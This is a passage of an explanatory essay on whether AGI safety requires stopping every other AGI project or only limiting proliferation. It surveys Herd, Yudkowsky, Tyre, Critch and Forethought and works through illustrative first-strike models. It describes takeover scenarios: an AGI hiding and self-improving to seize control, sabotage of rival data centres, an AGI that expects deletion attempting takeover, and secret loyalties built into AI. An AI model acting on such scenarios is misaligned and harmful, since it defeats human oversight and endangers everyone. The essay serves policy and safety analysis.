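# Limiting the Spread of AGI or Stopping Every Other Project: What Safety Requires

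## The two requirements and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are openly trying to build it. Most AGI safety research is about how to make such a system do what people want. Solving that technical problem would still leave a political one. Several companies or governments might each have an AGI that obeys them, and one of them might order its system to attack the others or seize power. Some people think safety then requires stopping every AGI project except one. Others think a few projects controlled by different people could continue, as long as no more join them.

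On 5 November 2024, Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, published *Intent alignment as a stepping-stone to value alignment* on the online forum LessWrong. The essay proposes two steps: build an AGI that follows orders, then use it to work out how to build one that acts for people in general. The disagreement came up in a short exchange that month, when a reader asked whether this plan depended on a pivotal act, meaning a decisive action, usually by the first AGI project, that prevents others from building dangerous AGI. The reader feared that without one, somebody who cares nothing for other people could use an obedient AGI to take permanent control before anyone had finished the second step.

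Herd replied that the plan does require limiting the spread of AGI, but does not clearly require shutting down all other AGI projects. He thought a handful of AGIs under different people "might be stable" if those people communicated well and reached agreements, though perhaps only until somebody malicious or reckless joined them. He used the word "proliferation" deliberately, because he saw a similarity to the nuclear standoff among a handful of states.

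The reader replied that to hold such a state for more than a trivial time, with reasonable certainty, governments would at the very least need a hard ban on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They would also need international agreements that strictly enforce transparency and restrict compute (the specialised chips that AI runs on, and the calculations those chips perform), and they would have to use force directly if necessary. Herd largely agreed. He said the use of force was nothing new, since all laws and treaties are ultimately backed by it. He thought a ban on open-source AI would probably be needed eventually, but not until well in the future, and he expected the discussion to be very different once people could see a clearly human-level AGI. He added that any government imposing such rules would have to promise everyone a share in the benefits of AGI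 and keep that promise at least decently well.

The two agreed more than the first question and answer suggest. Both would have governments stop the spread of AGI, by force if necessary, but they did not settle whether stopping newcomers is enough. Neither offered evidence beyond the nuclear comparison. Herd's "might be stable" is a guess, and in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025) he disclaims any expertise in government or law. Whether the guess is right matters a good deal, because sabotaging another great power's AGI project could start a war.

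### What the terms mean

Definitions of AGI require different levels of ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which researchers can check with the test batteries that psychologists give to people. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, give the example of a system that could substitute for any human remote worker. That standard suits this dispute better because remote workers include weapons engineers and AI researchers, whose work would worry a rival. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means an AI system far more capable than the best people at nearly everything.

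The controller is the person, company or government whose orders an AGI follows. Herd calls it the principal. It can be hard to identify, and *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), also by Herd, lists open questions about it: what the system does if its principal dies, how it tells the principal from an impostor, and whose instruction takes priority when a group shares the authority. Control can also change hands. A government could forcibly take over a company on its own territory that is becoming extremely powerful, which *AGI and World Government*, by the research organisation Forethought, treats as a serious possibility. A takeover can change the number of controllers. Herd's example of a small group, in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), is a few AGIs under US control and one under Chinese control. That world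 has four controllers if three American companies each command their own system, but only two if the US government takes charge of all three.

An AGI has intent alignment when it reliably does what its controller wants, whatever that is. Herd gives the example of a good employee who, when told to increase sales of one product, doesn't take customers away from another of the firm's products, because the boss might well not want that. Even when certain that the boss needs a holiday, the employee asks before arranging one. The post *intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025) argues that one person's urges conflict with each other, and a group's even more so, so there may be no definite "intent" to align anything to. That may be a serious problem for engineers, but it matters less for this report, because an AGI that carries out an order to disable a rival's data centres threatens the rival however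 muddled the controller's deeper wishes are.

Value alignment means that an AGI acts for the good of people in general, no matter who gives the orders. If a controller orders an attack on another country's hospitals, a value-aligned AGI refuses, while an intent-aligned one complies. Herd expects the first AGIs to be intent-aligned, partly because he thinks this is easier to achieve and partly because the people who run AGI projects prefer their own values to the average of everyone's. If the first AGIs were value-aligned instead, much of the dispute would disappear, because several systems that all worked for people in general would have little reason to fight each other.

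Recursive self-improvement is an AI system improving AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next. In an invented example, the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the whole infinite series fits inside two years (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24). A rival follows the same path six months behind. When the leader completes its first generation, the rival is one generation behind. Ten and a half months later, the leader has completed its fourth and the rival only its first. Real projects would run short of chips, electricity and time for experiments well before the series ran out, so the example is not a forecast, but it shows how a lag that hardly matters between ordinary companies could matter a lot between AGI projects. Barnett and Scher distinguish a loop that runs through software alone from loops that include hardware design,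 hardware production or the wider economy. A software loop could run on chips its owner already has, which would presumably leave outsiders less to notice.

A world is unipolar when one actor dominates it and multipolar when several are each strong enough to resist the others. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes these as ends of a spectrum. At the unipolar extreme, a single global authority runs one superintelligent system and keeps the peace through strict surveillance and enforcement, while at the other extreme power is spread across a diverse network of AI agents and human actors. Forethought describes one way a world could become unipolar, in which an AGI project gains so much from a fast and concentrated burst of AI progress that it becomes a world government in practice. A private company is the least likely to do this, because its government starts with far more hard power and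 can step in. Herd calls his handful of AGIs "weakly multipolar", which seems right.

The remaining term is "stable", and most of the argument depends on it. A world of few AGIs is stable if no controller expects to gain by attacking or by breaking the limits, and if accidents or new leaders do not soon upset this. A world in which two controllers could each destroy the other's data centres overnight, with no risk of retaliation, is not stable even if they are on good terms, because each has a reason to strike first. Herd's version meets this definition only in part. When he writes "Until someone malevolent or foolish enough gets involved", he concedes that the arrangement may end. A later note to his longer essay of August 2024, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, says more bluntly that the world could survive a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, "but not indefinitely".

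How much that concession weakens his argument depends on how long the arrangement has to last. Suppose, for illustration, that each controller has a 1 per cent chance per year of doing something catastrophic, independently of the others. The chance that n controllers get through T years without a catastrophe is then 0.99 raised to the power n × T. Over ten years, that is about 82 per cent for two controllers, 60 per cent for five and 5 per cent for thirty. For five controllers over fifty years, it is about 8 per cent. The independence is unrealistic, since one controller's recklessness would frighten the rest, and nobody knows the true rate. But in this simple model the risk depends only on the number of controllers multiplied by the number of years, so five controllers for ten years are as risky as two for twenty-five. Herd's plan needs the handful of controllers to avoid catastrophe only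 until somebody has used an obedient AGI to solve value alignment, but he doesn't estimate how long that would take.

### One project, a few, or none

People who talk about stopping AGI may have any of three arrangements in mind, and the vocabulary does not help.

A halt of all other projects means that one AGI project continues and every other one stops, by force or by agreement. A pivotal act would bring this about abruptly. Barnett and Scher describe a slower way, which they call the US National Project. The US government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. It would have to keep its lead, avoid a war with the countries it was overtaking, prevent a power grab from within, and turn better AI into a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overpower all rivals together.

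Under a limit on proliferation, a few AGI projects with different controllers continue and no new ones get started. Herd defended this position in the exchange. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a version in which the United States and China agree to work together to keep AGI from other states and from non-state groups. They would offer everyone else a share of the material wealth that AGI creates, and they would enforce the deal with AI-aided surveillance and software intrusion. Herd thinks that having fewer controllers would mean fewer chances of reckless or malicious use, but that anyone malign who captured one of the few AGIs might be impossible to dislodge.

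A moratorium is an agreement under which nobody, including the leader, builds more advanced systems for a time. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, favour a moratorium, which they call the Halt. A later MIRI report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a possible treaty that would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, possibly for decades. MIRI's researchers admit that the treaty would forgo useful AI capabilities and open some paths to authoritarian rule. They could point to some public support. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

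Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, draw much the same lines when they separate monopoly, multipolar and moratorium strategies.

Herd's position and its rival disagree about the first two arrangements, which differ only in what happens to the existing projects behind the leader. Halting all other projects shuts these down, while limiting proliferation lets them continue but prevents new ones from starting. A moratorium is in principle a separate subject, but it keeps coming up in the argument.

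One reason is that some people reject both of the other arrangements. Barnett and Scher are much less optimistic about a stable multipolar world because they expect defences to fall short against AI-enabled attacks, especially biological ones. A single builder doesn't reassure them either, because they expect whoever wins the race to produce a superintelligence that nobody controls. They rate the US National Project as high-risk for loss of control, war and locking in a bad regime, and low-risk only for misuse. They rate their Halt as low-risk for everything except lock-in, which they rate as medium-risk. These ratings are the judgement of two people with a declared favourite, and they depend on the assumption that alignment is hard, which the Herd exchange sets aside.

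Herd also ended up near a moratorium. In the conclusions he added to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he hoped that the first people to hold AGI would declare a global moratorium on its development and spread, enforce it with their own AGIs, and share the benefits widely enough to bring other governments on board. This mixes a moratorium with a limit on proliferation, because those who already have AGI keep it and use it to police everyone else. If the few who hold AGI could improve their systems as fast as they liked, recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a decisive one and upset the balance between them. An agreement to keep newcomers out would therefore probably also have to limit how far its members develop their own systems, which is a partial moratorium.

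Both sides of the dispute assume that controllers can control their systems and that the danger therefore comes from the people giving the orders. Such control is not yet assured. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, names losing control of AI systems among the serious risks and calls for slower gains in capability.

Granting the assumption, Herd's position has two requirements. A few AGIs under different controllers must be able to coexist for as long as the plan requires, and somebody must be able to keep others from joining them. His opponents also need the second, because limiting the world to one AGI project means keeping out newcomers as well as shutting down existing rivals. It may already be late for either plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei considers a world in which "a sizable number of actors" can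 build powerful AI.

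## Arguments for stopping every other project, and the replies

The case for allowing only one AGI project depends on a prediction about what rival controllers would do to each other. Herd himself spelled out that prediction in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* in August 2024, three months before the exchange in which he defended allowing a handful of AGIs. He asked readers to convince him he was wrong or give him stronger arguments that he was right.

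### A strike that nobody can answer

Herd considers AGIs that follow orders and argues that the first of them will probably not stop the others. He expects AI to improve fairly gradually, so the first AGI could not do anything as dramatic as sending out microscopic robots to melt the world's AI chips. Instead, it would have to hack into rival projects to sabotage them and then monitor the world for new ones. That could fail or escalate into nuclear war. The people running a company might not dare to try. A government is more likely to try, but the risk of nuclear war would then be higher.

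If nobody tries to stop the other projects, more and more groups get AGIs capable of recursive self-improvement, and eventually one of them tells its system to hide, improve itself and take over. The first group to do this probably wins. Herd imagines the AGI building factories that build more factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary, until it has invented a weapon that will work. His less exotic examples are drones and missiles aimed at rival controllers and their data centres, and deepfakes that set off a chain of nuclear launches.

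Herd compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma with a growing number of players and no second round. In the two-player version, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. People who play it repeatedly can often cooperate, because each can punish a betrayal in the next round. The losers among Herd's controllers can't do this because they are dead or powerless.

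The comparison only fits controllers who would rather own the world than share it. Many people would prefer peace as long as everyone else kept it, and would strike only out of fear. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game or stag hunt. Suppose such a controller values peace at 100, winning by a first strike at 60 and suffering one at 0, and a first strike always works. Waiting is the better choice as long as the chance that nobody else strikes is above 60 per cent. If the controller is 95 per cent sure that each rival won't strike, that chance is 63 per cent with nine rivals and just under 60 with ten. So adding an eleventh controller can make all of them want to strike, even those who would much prefer peace. If they are only 80 per cent sure of each rival, at most three controllers can coexist.

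These numbers are invented, but they show that an argument can make thirty AGIs look hopeless without ruling out three. Peace among a handful would still require each controller to trust the others a good deal, and a first strike must not be too attractive. If the victim could retaliate, the 60 would fall and peace could survive with less trust.

A secret project has to start with a small share of the resources that its rivals use openly, a disadvantage that Herd omits. If it begins with 1 per cent of a rival's capacity and both double at the same rate, it never catches up. If it doubles every two months and the rival every six, it catches up after about twenty months. If the rival has agreed not to grow at all, the secret project needs only about thirteen. So if a few controllers agreed to restrain their own systems, cheating would become more rewarding, and they would need to be able to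 find a hidden factory within about a year of its starting to grow.

Herd considered universal surveillance by a coalition of loosely cooperating AGIs and their controllers. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has suggested that encryption might let such a coalition watch for dangerous projects without abolishing privacy, but Herd didn't know whether that was possible.

Herd first claimed that the first group or groups to control AGI probably wouldn't attempt a pivotal act before it spread. The discussion under the essay changed his mind. Two days after posting, he added that they probably would, even if the act was risky, because the danger now seemed so obvious. He thought that even a handful of superintelligences could not coexist indefinitely unless they found ways of coordinating that no human had thought of. He had already placed some hope in a "collective pivotal act", in which a small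 number of controllers with similar values act together. This would limit proliferation, since the existing controllers would jointly stop everyone else. Herd's argument is therefore a strong one against letting AGI spread, but a much weaker one against a second or third project that already exists.

### Yudkowsky's deadline

The idea that somebody must act before others catch up is older than Herd's essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, put it forward in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He predicted that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He reasoned that ever weaker actors become able to build AGI because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He argued that if all the powerful actors held back, they would only delay this outcome, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped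 across the whole Earth.

Yudkowsky concluded that while the actors with AGI are still "few or one", they must use it to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the graphics processors on which most AI runs. He uses it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be, not as a recommendation.

He also argued that no safe version of such an act exists. The other builders don't want to be stopped, and they are roughly as capable as the people who want to stop them. If people could stop them without AGI, somebody could do it now. A system that succeeds where people cannot must be able to do things people could not work out for themselves, and a system that capable is dangerous unless its builders have aligned it correctly on the first attempt.

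The weak point is the claim that the builders and those who want to stop them are evenly matched. This may be true of two AI companies, but not of a company and its own government, which can close a data centre without AGI. The claim looks much stronger between nuclear-armed states, which are the rivals that a halt of all other projects would have to deal with.

Yudkowsky's worry also differed from Herd's, which was deliberate attack. In Yudkowsky's argument, the next builder destroys the world by accident because nobody has learned to control what they build. If intent alignment works and every builder uses it, this reason for stopping the others largely disappears, and only Herd's remains. Some builders might still skip the precautions, particularly poor or hurried ones trying to catch up. That is a reason to keep latecomers out, but it gives little reason to stop an established rival whose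 AGI already does what it is told.

### When the attacker has the advantage

Neither argument works if defending is easier than attacking. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre, another LessWrong writer, set out what would have to be true for a pivotal act to be necessary in a world where the best AI systems stay close in ability. Conflict between AGIs would have to favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and the weapon would have to be either cheap to develop and deploy or easy to hide.

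If defence is as easy as attack, building defences makes at least as much sense as striking first. To explore how much intelligence matters, Tyre imagines two AIs fighting with fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other with 150, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent one needs to match the other. If a few are enough, the side with more factories is fairly safe from a more intelligent opponent. If no realistic number is enough, a small lead in intelligence could be fatal to everyone else.

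A ban has some chance of working against a weapon that is expensive and conspicuous. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but building them takes scarce uranium and a difficult development programme, which has allowed the international community to hold the number of nuclear powers to about nine. Tyre thinks there would be very little hope of preventing their spread or use if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

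Tyre thinks that AGI conflict will probably meet these conditions because of what he calls adverse selection, which means that the attacker chooses where to attack. If defence is stronger than attack in cyberspace, in the air and at sea but hopeless against some engineered disease, the attacker will use the disease. The outcome of the whole conflict then depends on the defender's weakest front.

Rough arithmetic supports this step but also shows a gap in it. Say each possible front has a 5 per cent chance of favouring the attacker, independently of the rest. With twenty fronts, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent, and with fifty it is 92 per cent. But the same front must also be cheap or quiet to exploit. If one in five is, the chance that some front meets both conditions is only 18 per cent with twenty fronts and 40 per cent with fifty.

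A reader objected that Russia failed to demolish Ukraine, though by Tyre's reasoning its choice of many avenues of attack should have made this easy. Weapons that strongly favour the attacker seem to be rare, and those that exist may win only part of a war. German submarines in the First World War had a stranglehold on Allied shipping in the Atlantic, but Germany still lost.

Tyre was unsure what to make of this and offered two answers. The first is that aggressors usually want to conquer their victims or take what they have, and total war is rare. If Russia had wanted to destroy the Ukrainian people and state completely, its nuclear weapons would have been enough. The second is that history gives a biased sample. When either attack or defence has an overwhelming advantage, the conflict ends quickly or never starts, so people mostly remember the wars in between.

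The first answer seems right, but it concedes that total annihilation is of little use to a controller who wants to rule the survivors, or who has to live on the same planet afterwards. An attacker would need to be able to destroy a rival's AGI without ruining everything else, which might mean destroying only its chips and data and killing a few hundred people. Tyre guesses that total war would be more common between AGI systems if they fought to pre-empt future competition, but adds that this needs more thought. The second answer is less satisfying, because it could explain away any number of evenly balanced wars. The war in Ukraine is also no evidence about the effect of superior intelligence, since neither side had the kind of lead in intelligence Tyre has in mind.

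The submarine example changes the estimate again. If only half of the cheap, attacker-friendly fronts are enough to win the whole conflict, the chance of finding one among twenty falls to about 10 per cent. This is fairly reassuring only if the list of fronts stays the same, and Tyre expects it to grow. Even if defence is ahead when the first AGIs capable of science and engineering arrive, he expects the next generation to bring new weapons within a few months and change the balance again. By the time five hundred fronts have opened, the same assumptions give a 92 per cent chance that at least one allows a cheap and decisive attack. The true figure should be lower because defenders can close some of these gaps, but even if a few AGIs could coexist safely for five years, their coexistence could still be doomed to fail within fifty.

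A controller might also win without a surprise attack. Tyre describes a smarter system that makes money on the stock market, or by selling better products, until after months and years it has more resources than everyone else as well as more intelligence. It could then build more robots and weapons than anyone else.

Tyre does describe a world that would not need a pivotal act. If his conditions fail, a large number of reasonably well-aligned AI systems could defend against the strongest one, as long as it is not too far ahead of the second strongest and the systems don't collude. He thinks a pivotal act is probably necessary, but it could come from a single group, a state or a coalition of states. A coalition could leave several AGIs in existence, but its members would face the same temptations as any other controllers, so they would still have to watch each other after shutting everyone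 else out.

Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion by considering a different danger, AGIs that obey nobody. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that good AGIs could often fail to stop bad ones, because attack is easier than defence, the good ones have limited resources, and people would not trust them with the powers they needed. According to Herd, Byrnes concentrates on extremely destructive attacks that come before societies and computer networks have strengthened their defences, and above all on an AGI that triggers a full nuclear exchange. The remedies Byrnes considers are all drastic. People could forcibly prevent the creation of any AGI, let friendly AGIs act without human correction, or build a massive defence system after a catastrophe.

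An AGI outside anyone's control may be harder to deter than a person who controls one and has a family and a country to lose. An AGI that expects its developers to delete it has little reason to be cautious. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that such a system might attempt a takeover even at poor odds. But the same reasoning suggests that weak systems would try too, and that their failures would warn people before stronger ones arrived.

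Herd thinks Byrnes's scenario is less likely than his own because he expects instruction-following to mostly work. If Byrnes is right, every additional builder adds to the danger, even if its intentions are peaceful. That supports having very few builders or none, but it doesn't especially favor a single winner, who could also lose control.

### What a plan to stop the others does to the others

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts much of the reasoning behind pivotal acts but rejects the conclusion. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets all the others continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one eventually. (He prefers to say that "the world allows" this, rather than that the group does.) But he denies that the first group should therefore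 use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

His main point is that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. The organisation has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Outsiders become reluctant to work with it. As it grows, its staff start to wonder which of their colleagues might betray the plan. If it ever gets a powerful AGI, it will be under pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves. Employees also leave and talk about the plan. Once rival companies learn that somebody intends to invade their data centres, they fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks.

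Critch thinks AI companies don't have to stop other projects themselves. Before they reach AGI, they will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which they can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch also thinks humanity should develop devices that can disable AI hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, as long as the AGI developers are not the ones planning to build them.

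Critch's objection seems a good argument against a private company that secretly prepares to sabotage its competitors, though it is uncertain how much difference the fear of sabotage would make, because AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to race. Rivals would also fear a government with such a plan. If the US government built the means to shut down any AGI project in the world, China, which has nuclear weapons, would have good reason to be frightened. The objection is weakest against enforcement by a body that includes the main rivals, but they would probably then keep their own projects.

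One commenter told Critch that people who favour pivotal acts have considered institutions but don't expect to persuade them, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and somebody with unlimited political power would need no special technology, but any realistic plan needs some of both. On this view, a jointly enforced limit requires more political skill than a pivotal act but relies less on the AI.

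A third commenter questioned the premise that Critch shares with his opponents. If the first AGI is safe, its controllers could supply vaccines against engineered diseases, threaten to shut down any AI that attacks people, and help rivals reach agreements, without stopping anyone in advance. Their lead might grow through ordinary commercial success. The commenter later noticed a serious problem with this argument, which assumes that the safe project keeps its lead. Safety takes time and money, so less careful projects could overtake it.

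### Danger without an attack

Critch is not optimistic about a world of many AGIs. *TASRA* (2023), which he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, classifies the risks that AI poses to whole societies according to whose actions cause the harm, whether those people act together and whether they act deliberately. Some of the harms come from unanticipated interactions among many AI systems, even if nobody intends them.

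He considers this danger greater than that of a single runaway AI. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he put the chance of extinction from one out-of-control system at 15 to 25 per cent, and from interactions among individually "safe" AGIs at about 50 per cent. By "safe" he meant that they obey their creators and users, which is very close to intent alignment. The following year, in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he raised the first figure to about 35 per cent and kept the second at 50. By his later estimates, people keep control of the first AGIs in 65 per cent of futures, but roughly three quarters of those futures still end in extinction.

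Critch describes a gradual process in which companies automate one industry after another until machines can run an entire economy without people. Its pollution, resource use or conflicts then make it impossible for humans to survive. Obedient AGIs don't prevent this, because they obey owners who are content to let it happen. He estimates that between 1 and 10 per cent of people would tolerate it, and that the process would make those people more powerful.

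The probabilities are one person's forecasts, and it is far from clear that the other 90 per cent would be unable to stop the process. But the mechanism shows a weakness in counting AGI projects. If three controllers rent their systems to every company on Earth, millions of companies are still competing, and the same is true if there is only one controller. Limiting proliferation or stopping every other project would therefore do little unless the controllers also restricted what their customers could do. Critch wants countries to coordinate worldwide to protect industries that serve people, such as healthcare, agriculture and education.

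Critch's dates also matter for Herd's plan, because he places 40 of his 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040. If he is even roughly right, avoiding war is not enough, because the controllers could lose control of the world to their customers while waiting for somebody to solve value alignment.

### Who controls the last project

Stopping every project but one removes the danger of war between AGIs but leaves that project's controller accountable to nobody. The most careful comparison of these two risks is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), although it covers a narrower case. It compares several separate Western projects with a single one, which would probably work closely with the US government. China's projects continue in both scenarios, and the single Western project would form through a merger rather than sabotage.

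A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the merged project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition also does some good, because companies examine each other's systems for faults and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

Merging the Western projects could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling all Western chips might give the United States a larger lead, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to hold the Americans back by blockading Taiwan. A large merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Slowing it down might also be politically hard if the government had justified it as a way to beat China.

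It is also uncertain whether merging projects would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also be a more tempting target, so foreign spies would probably try harder and start earlier. Forethought suspects that a merger would do more to protect models from ordinary thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive. If so, merging would help limit the number of newcomers but would not stop China, the rival that a halt would most need to stop.

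The researchers are most worried about abuse of power. With only one project, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and a reason to expose wrongdoing. The project would have no competitor to keep up with, so it could keep its best systems to itself. Its leaders could more easily build secret loyalties into its AI, which would then serve a particular person while appearing to serve everyone. It would also be closer to the President, because no other project would divide the government's attention. Rules could require it to share access and submit to oversight, but a project with that much power might change or ignore them, whereas competing companies have to sell their products to survive.

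Forethought's researchers think a merger would probably be bad on balance because of this concentration of power, but they hold that view very tentatively. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. Their judgement rests partly on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent. Someone who accepts Critch's estimate of 35 per cent might accept a greater risk of tyranny to reduce racing, if a merger would in fact reduce it.

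The objection is stronger when the single project is the only one in the world. Forethought's merged project still faces a Chinese competitor, which gives people who distrust it something to compare it with, but a worldwide winner has no competitor. The racing that worries Forethought would end once every other project had stopped, but until then it would be much fiercer, because every government would know that only one project would survive.

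Forethought also suggests ways to prevent the leading project from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Outsiders could supervise how it trains and uses its systems, or regulators could make it offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. More radically, regulators could require it to sell other AGI projects the weights (the trained parameters) of any model trained with no more than a tenth of the effective computing used for its best one. That would prevent the leader from getting too far ahead, which Tyre's system of mutual defence also requires. If only existing projects could buy the weights, the sales need not create any new controllers of AGI. This rule could work among American companies, but it is hard to imagine Washington selling such weights to Beijing.

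### The premises that need evidence

Several steps in these arguments are empirical claims. Yudkowsky's deadline depends on how quickly other groups catch up with the leader, which researchers can measure for today's AI systems. Herd's secret factory is possible only if a large project can hide its chips, electricity use and construction from people looking for it. Critch relies on governments to act once somebody shows them evidence of danger, and their behaviour so far gives some indication of whether they will. His claim that fear of sabotage makes rivals take more risks is also testable, at least in exercises with human players.

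The balance between attack and defence is harder to establish. A single cheap, decisive attack that nobody can detect in time would prove Tyre's point, but no amount of successful defence could disprove it, because there is no complete list of possible attacks and an AGI would presumably find some that people have missed. Anyone who insists on proof that defence will always win will therefore conclude that only one AGI can be allowed, whatever the evidence. Herd's case for allowing a handful only requires defences to hold for a limited number of years, against a few known controllers who have a great deal to lose.

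No measurement can decide how to weigh a permanent dictatorship against a war. Even if both were equally bad, a halt would be worthwhile only if it removed more risk than it added. Suppose letting several AGIs coexist until somebody solves value alignment carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. Forcing the remaining rivals to stop removes that risk, but adds a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophic war and, if there is no war, a 10 per cent risk of permanent dictatorship. That is about 24 per cent in total, so the halt is slightly worse. If the risk from coexistence is 40 per cent, the halt is much better. Herd, Yudkowsky and Tyre give reasons to think the risk from coexistence is high, but their arguments don't include an estimate of it for two or three controllers over a limited period, or a comparison with the risk of forcing a nuclear power to give up its AGI.

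## Models of attack and defence among several AGIs

Herd and Tyre both expect someone to strike first, but neither calculates how far ahead the attacker would have to be. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein built a model for this in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft they wrote during a fellowship at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model treats a conflict between two AGIs as a race between the leader's attack and the follower's defence.

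The draft does not seem to have appeared in a journal. The Center for AI Safety's profile of Kirk-Giannini gives a journal for another of the pair's papers but none for this one, and Goldstein's publication list on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, does not include it.

### When the leader wins

The model uses four lengths of time. Takeoff time runs from when an AGI comes into existence until it is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. Lag time is the gap between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's. Attack time and defence time are how long an AGI needs after takeoff to prepare and carry out an attack and a defence, respectively.

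Count the days from the start of the leader's takeoff. The leader can strike once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The follower starts later by the lag, and then needs its own takeoff time and defence time. The leader therefore wins outright if

takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence.

The same takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels:

attack < lag + defence.

The follower survives only if its lag is shorter than the attack time minus the defence time. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10, the follower must be less than 20 days behind. If defence takes longer than attack, the follower cannot survive any lag.

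Takeoff time cancels only because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume it is the same for both AGIs. If a careful follower spends 40 extra days on safety checks, the delay hurts it exactly as much as 40 more days of lag would.

Takeoff speed may also matter in another way. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that takes nine months to get from human level to a crossover point and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then have strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover. This makes no difference in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, where the outcome depends only on which side finishes first, not on how capable each side is. That is hard to believe if recursive self-improvement is fast. A leader several generations ahead would presumably need less time to prepare an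 attack, so takeoff speed would affect the result even though the takeoff term cancels in the model.

### Two numerical examples

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. The leader is bound to win if the lag alone is longer than the attack time, or if the defence time alone is. They imagine somebody who expects the lag to last months, attack and defence to take days, and defence to take about half as long as attack. That person might assign these probabilities to the six possible orders:

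| Order, longest first | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Leader wins |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Leader wins |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the sum |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the sum |

The rows in which the leader is certain to win add up to 0.92, and the leader can also win in the last two rows, so its probability of winning is at least 0.92. For example, if the attack takes 10 days, the lag is 6 days and the defence takes 5 days, the attack is the longest of the three, but it still finishes on day 10, a day before the defence.

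An exact probability requires more detailed guesses. Suppose each time follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean and a standard deviation, which measures spread. Then lag + defence − attack is also normally distributed, and the leader wins whenever this total is above zero. The total's mean is the sum of the first two means minus the third, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the three variances.

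In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the lag has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 3, the attack time a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the defence time a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The leader wins if the lag plus the defence time exceeds the attack time. The difference has a mean of 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3. Zero is about 17 standard deviations below the mean, so the leader's chance of winning is practically 1.

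In the other example, the lag falls to 15 and the attack time rises to 30, both with a deviation of 3, while the defence time stays the same. The combined mean is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 and the deviation is about 4.4. The leader wins only if the result is at least 2.75 deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 0.003.

A small change in the lag is enough to move from one answer to the other. If the units are days, lengthening the lag in the second example from 15 days to 27 raises the leader's chance to 50 per cent, and a lag of 35 days raises it to about 97 per cent. Researchers can measure the lags between today's developers, but they can't settle the question without also knowing whether an attack takes a week or a year.

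### Whether the leader would attack

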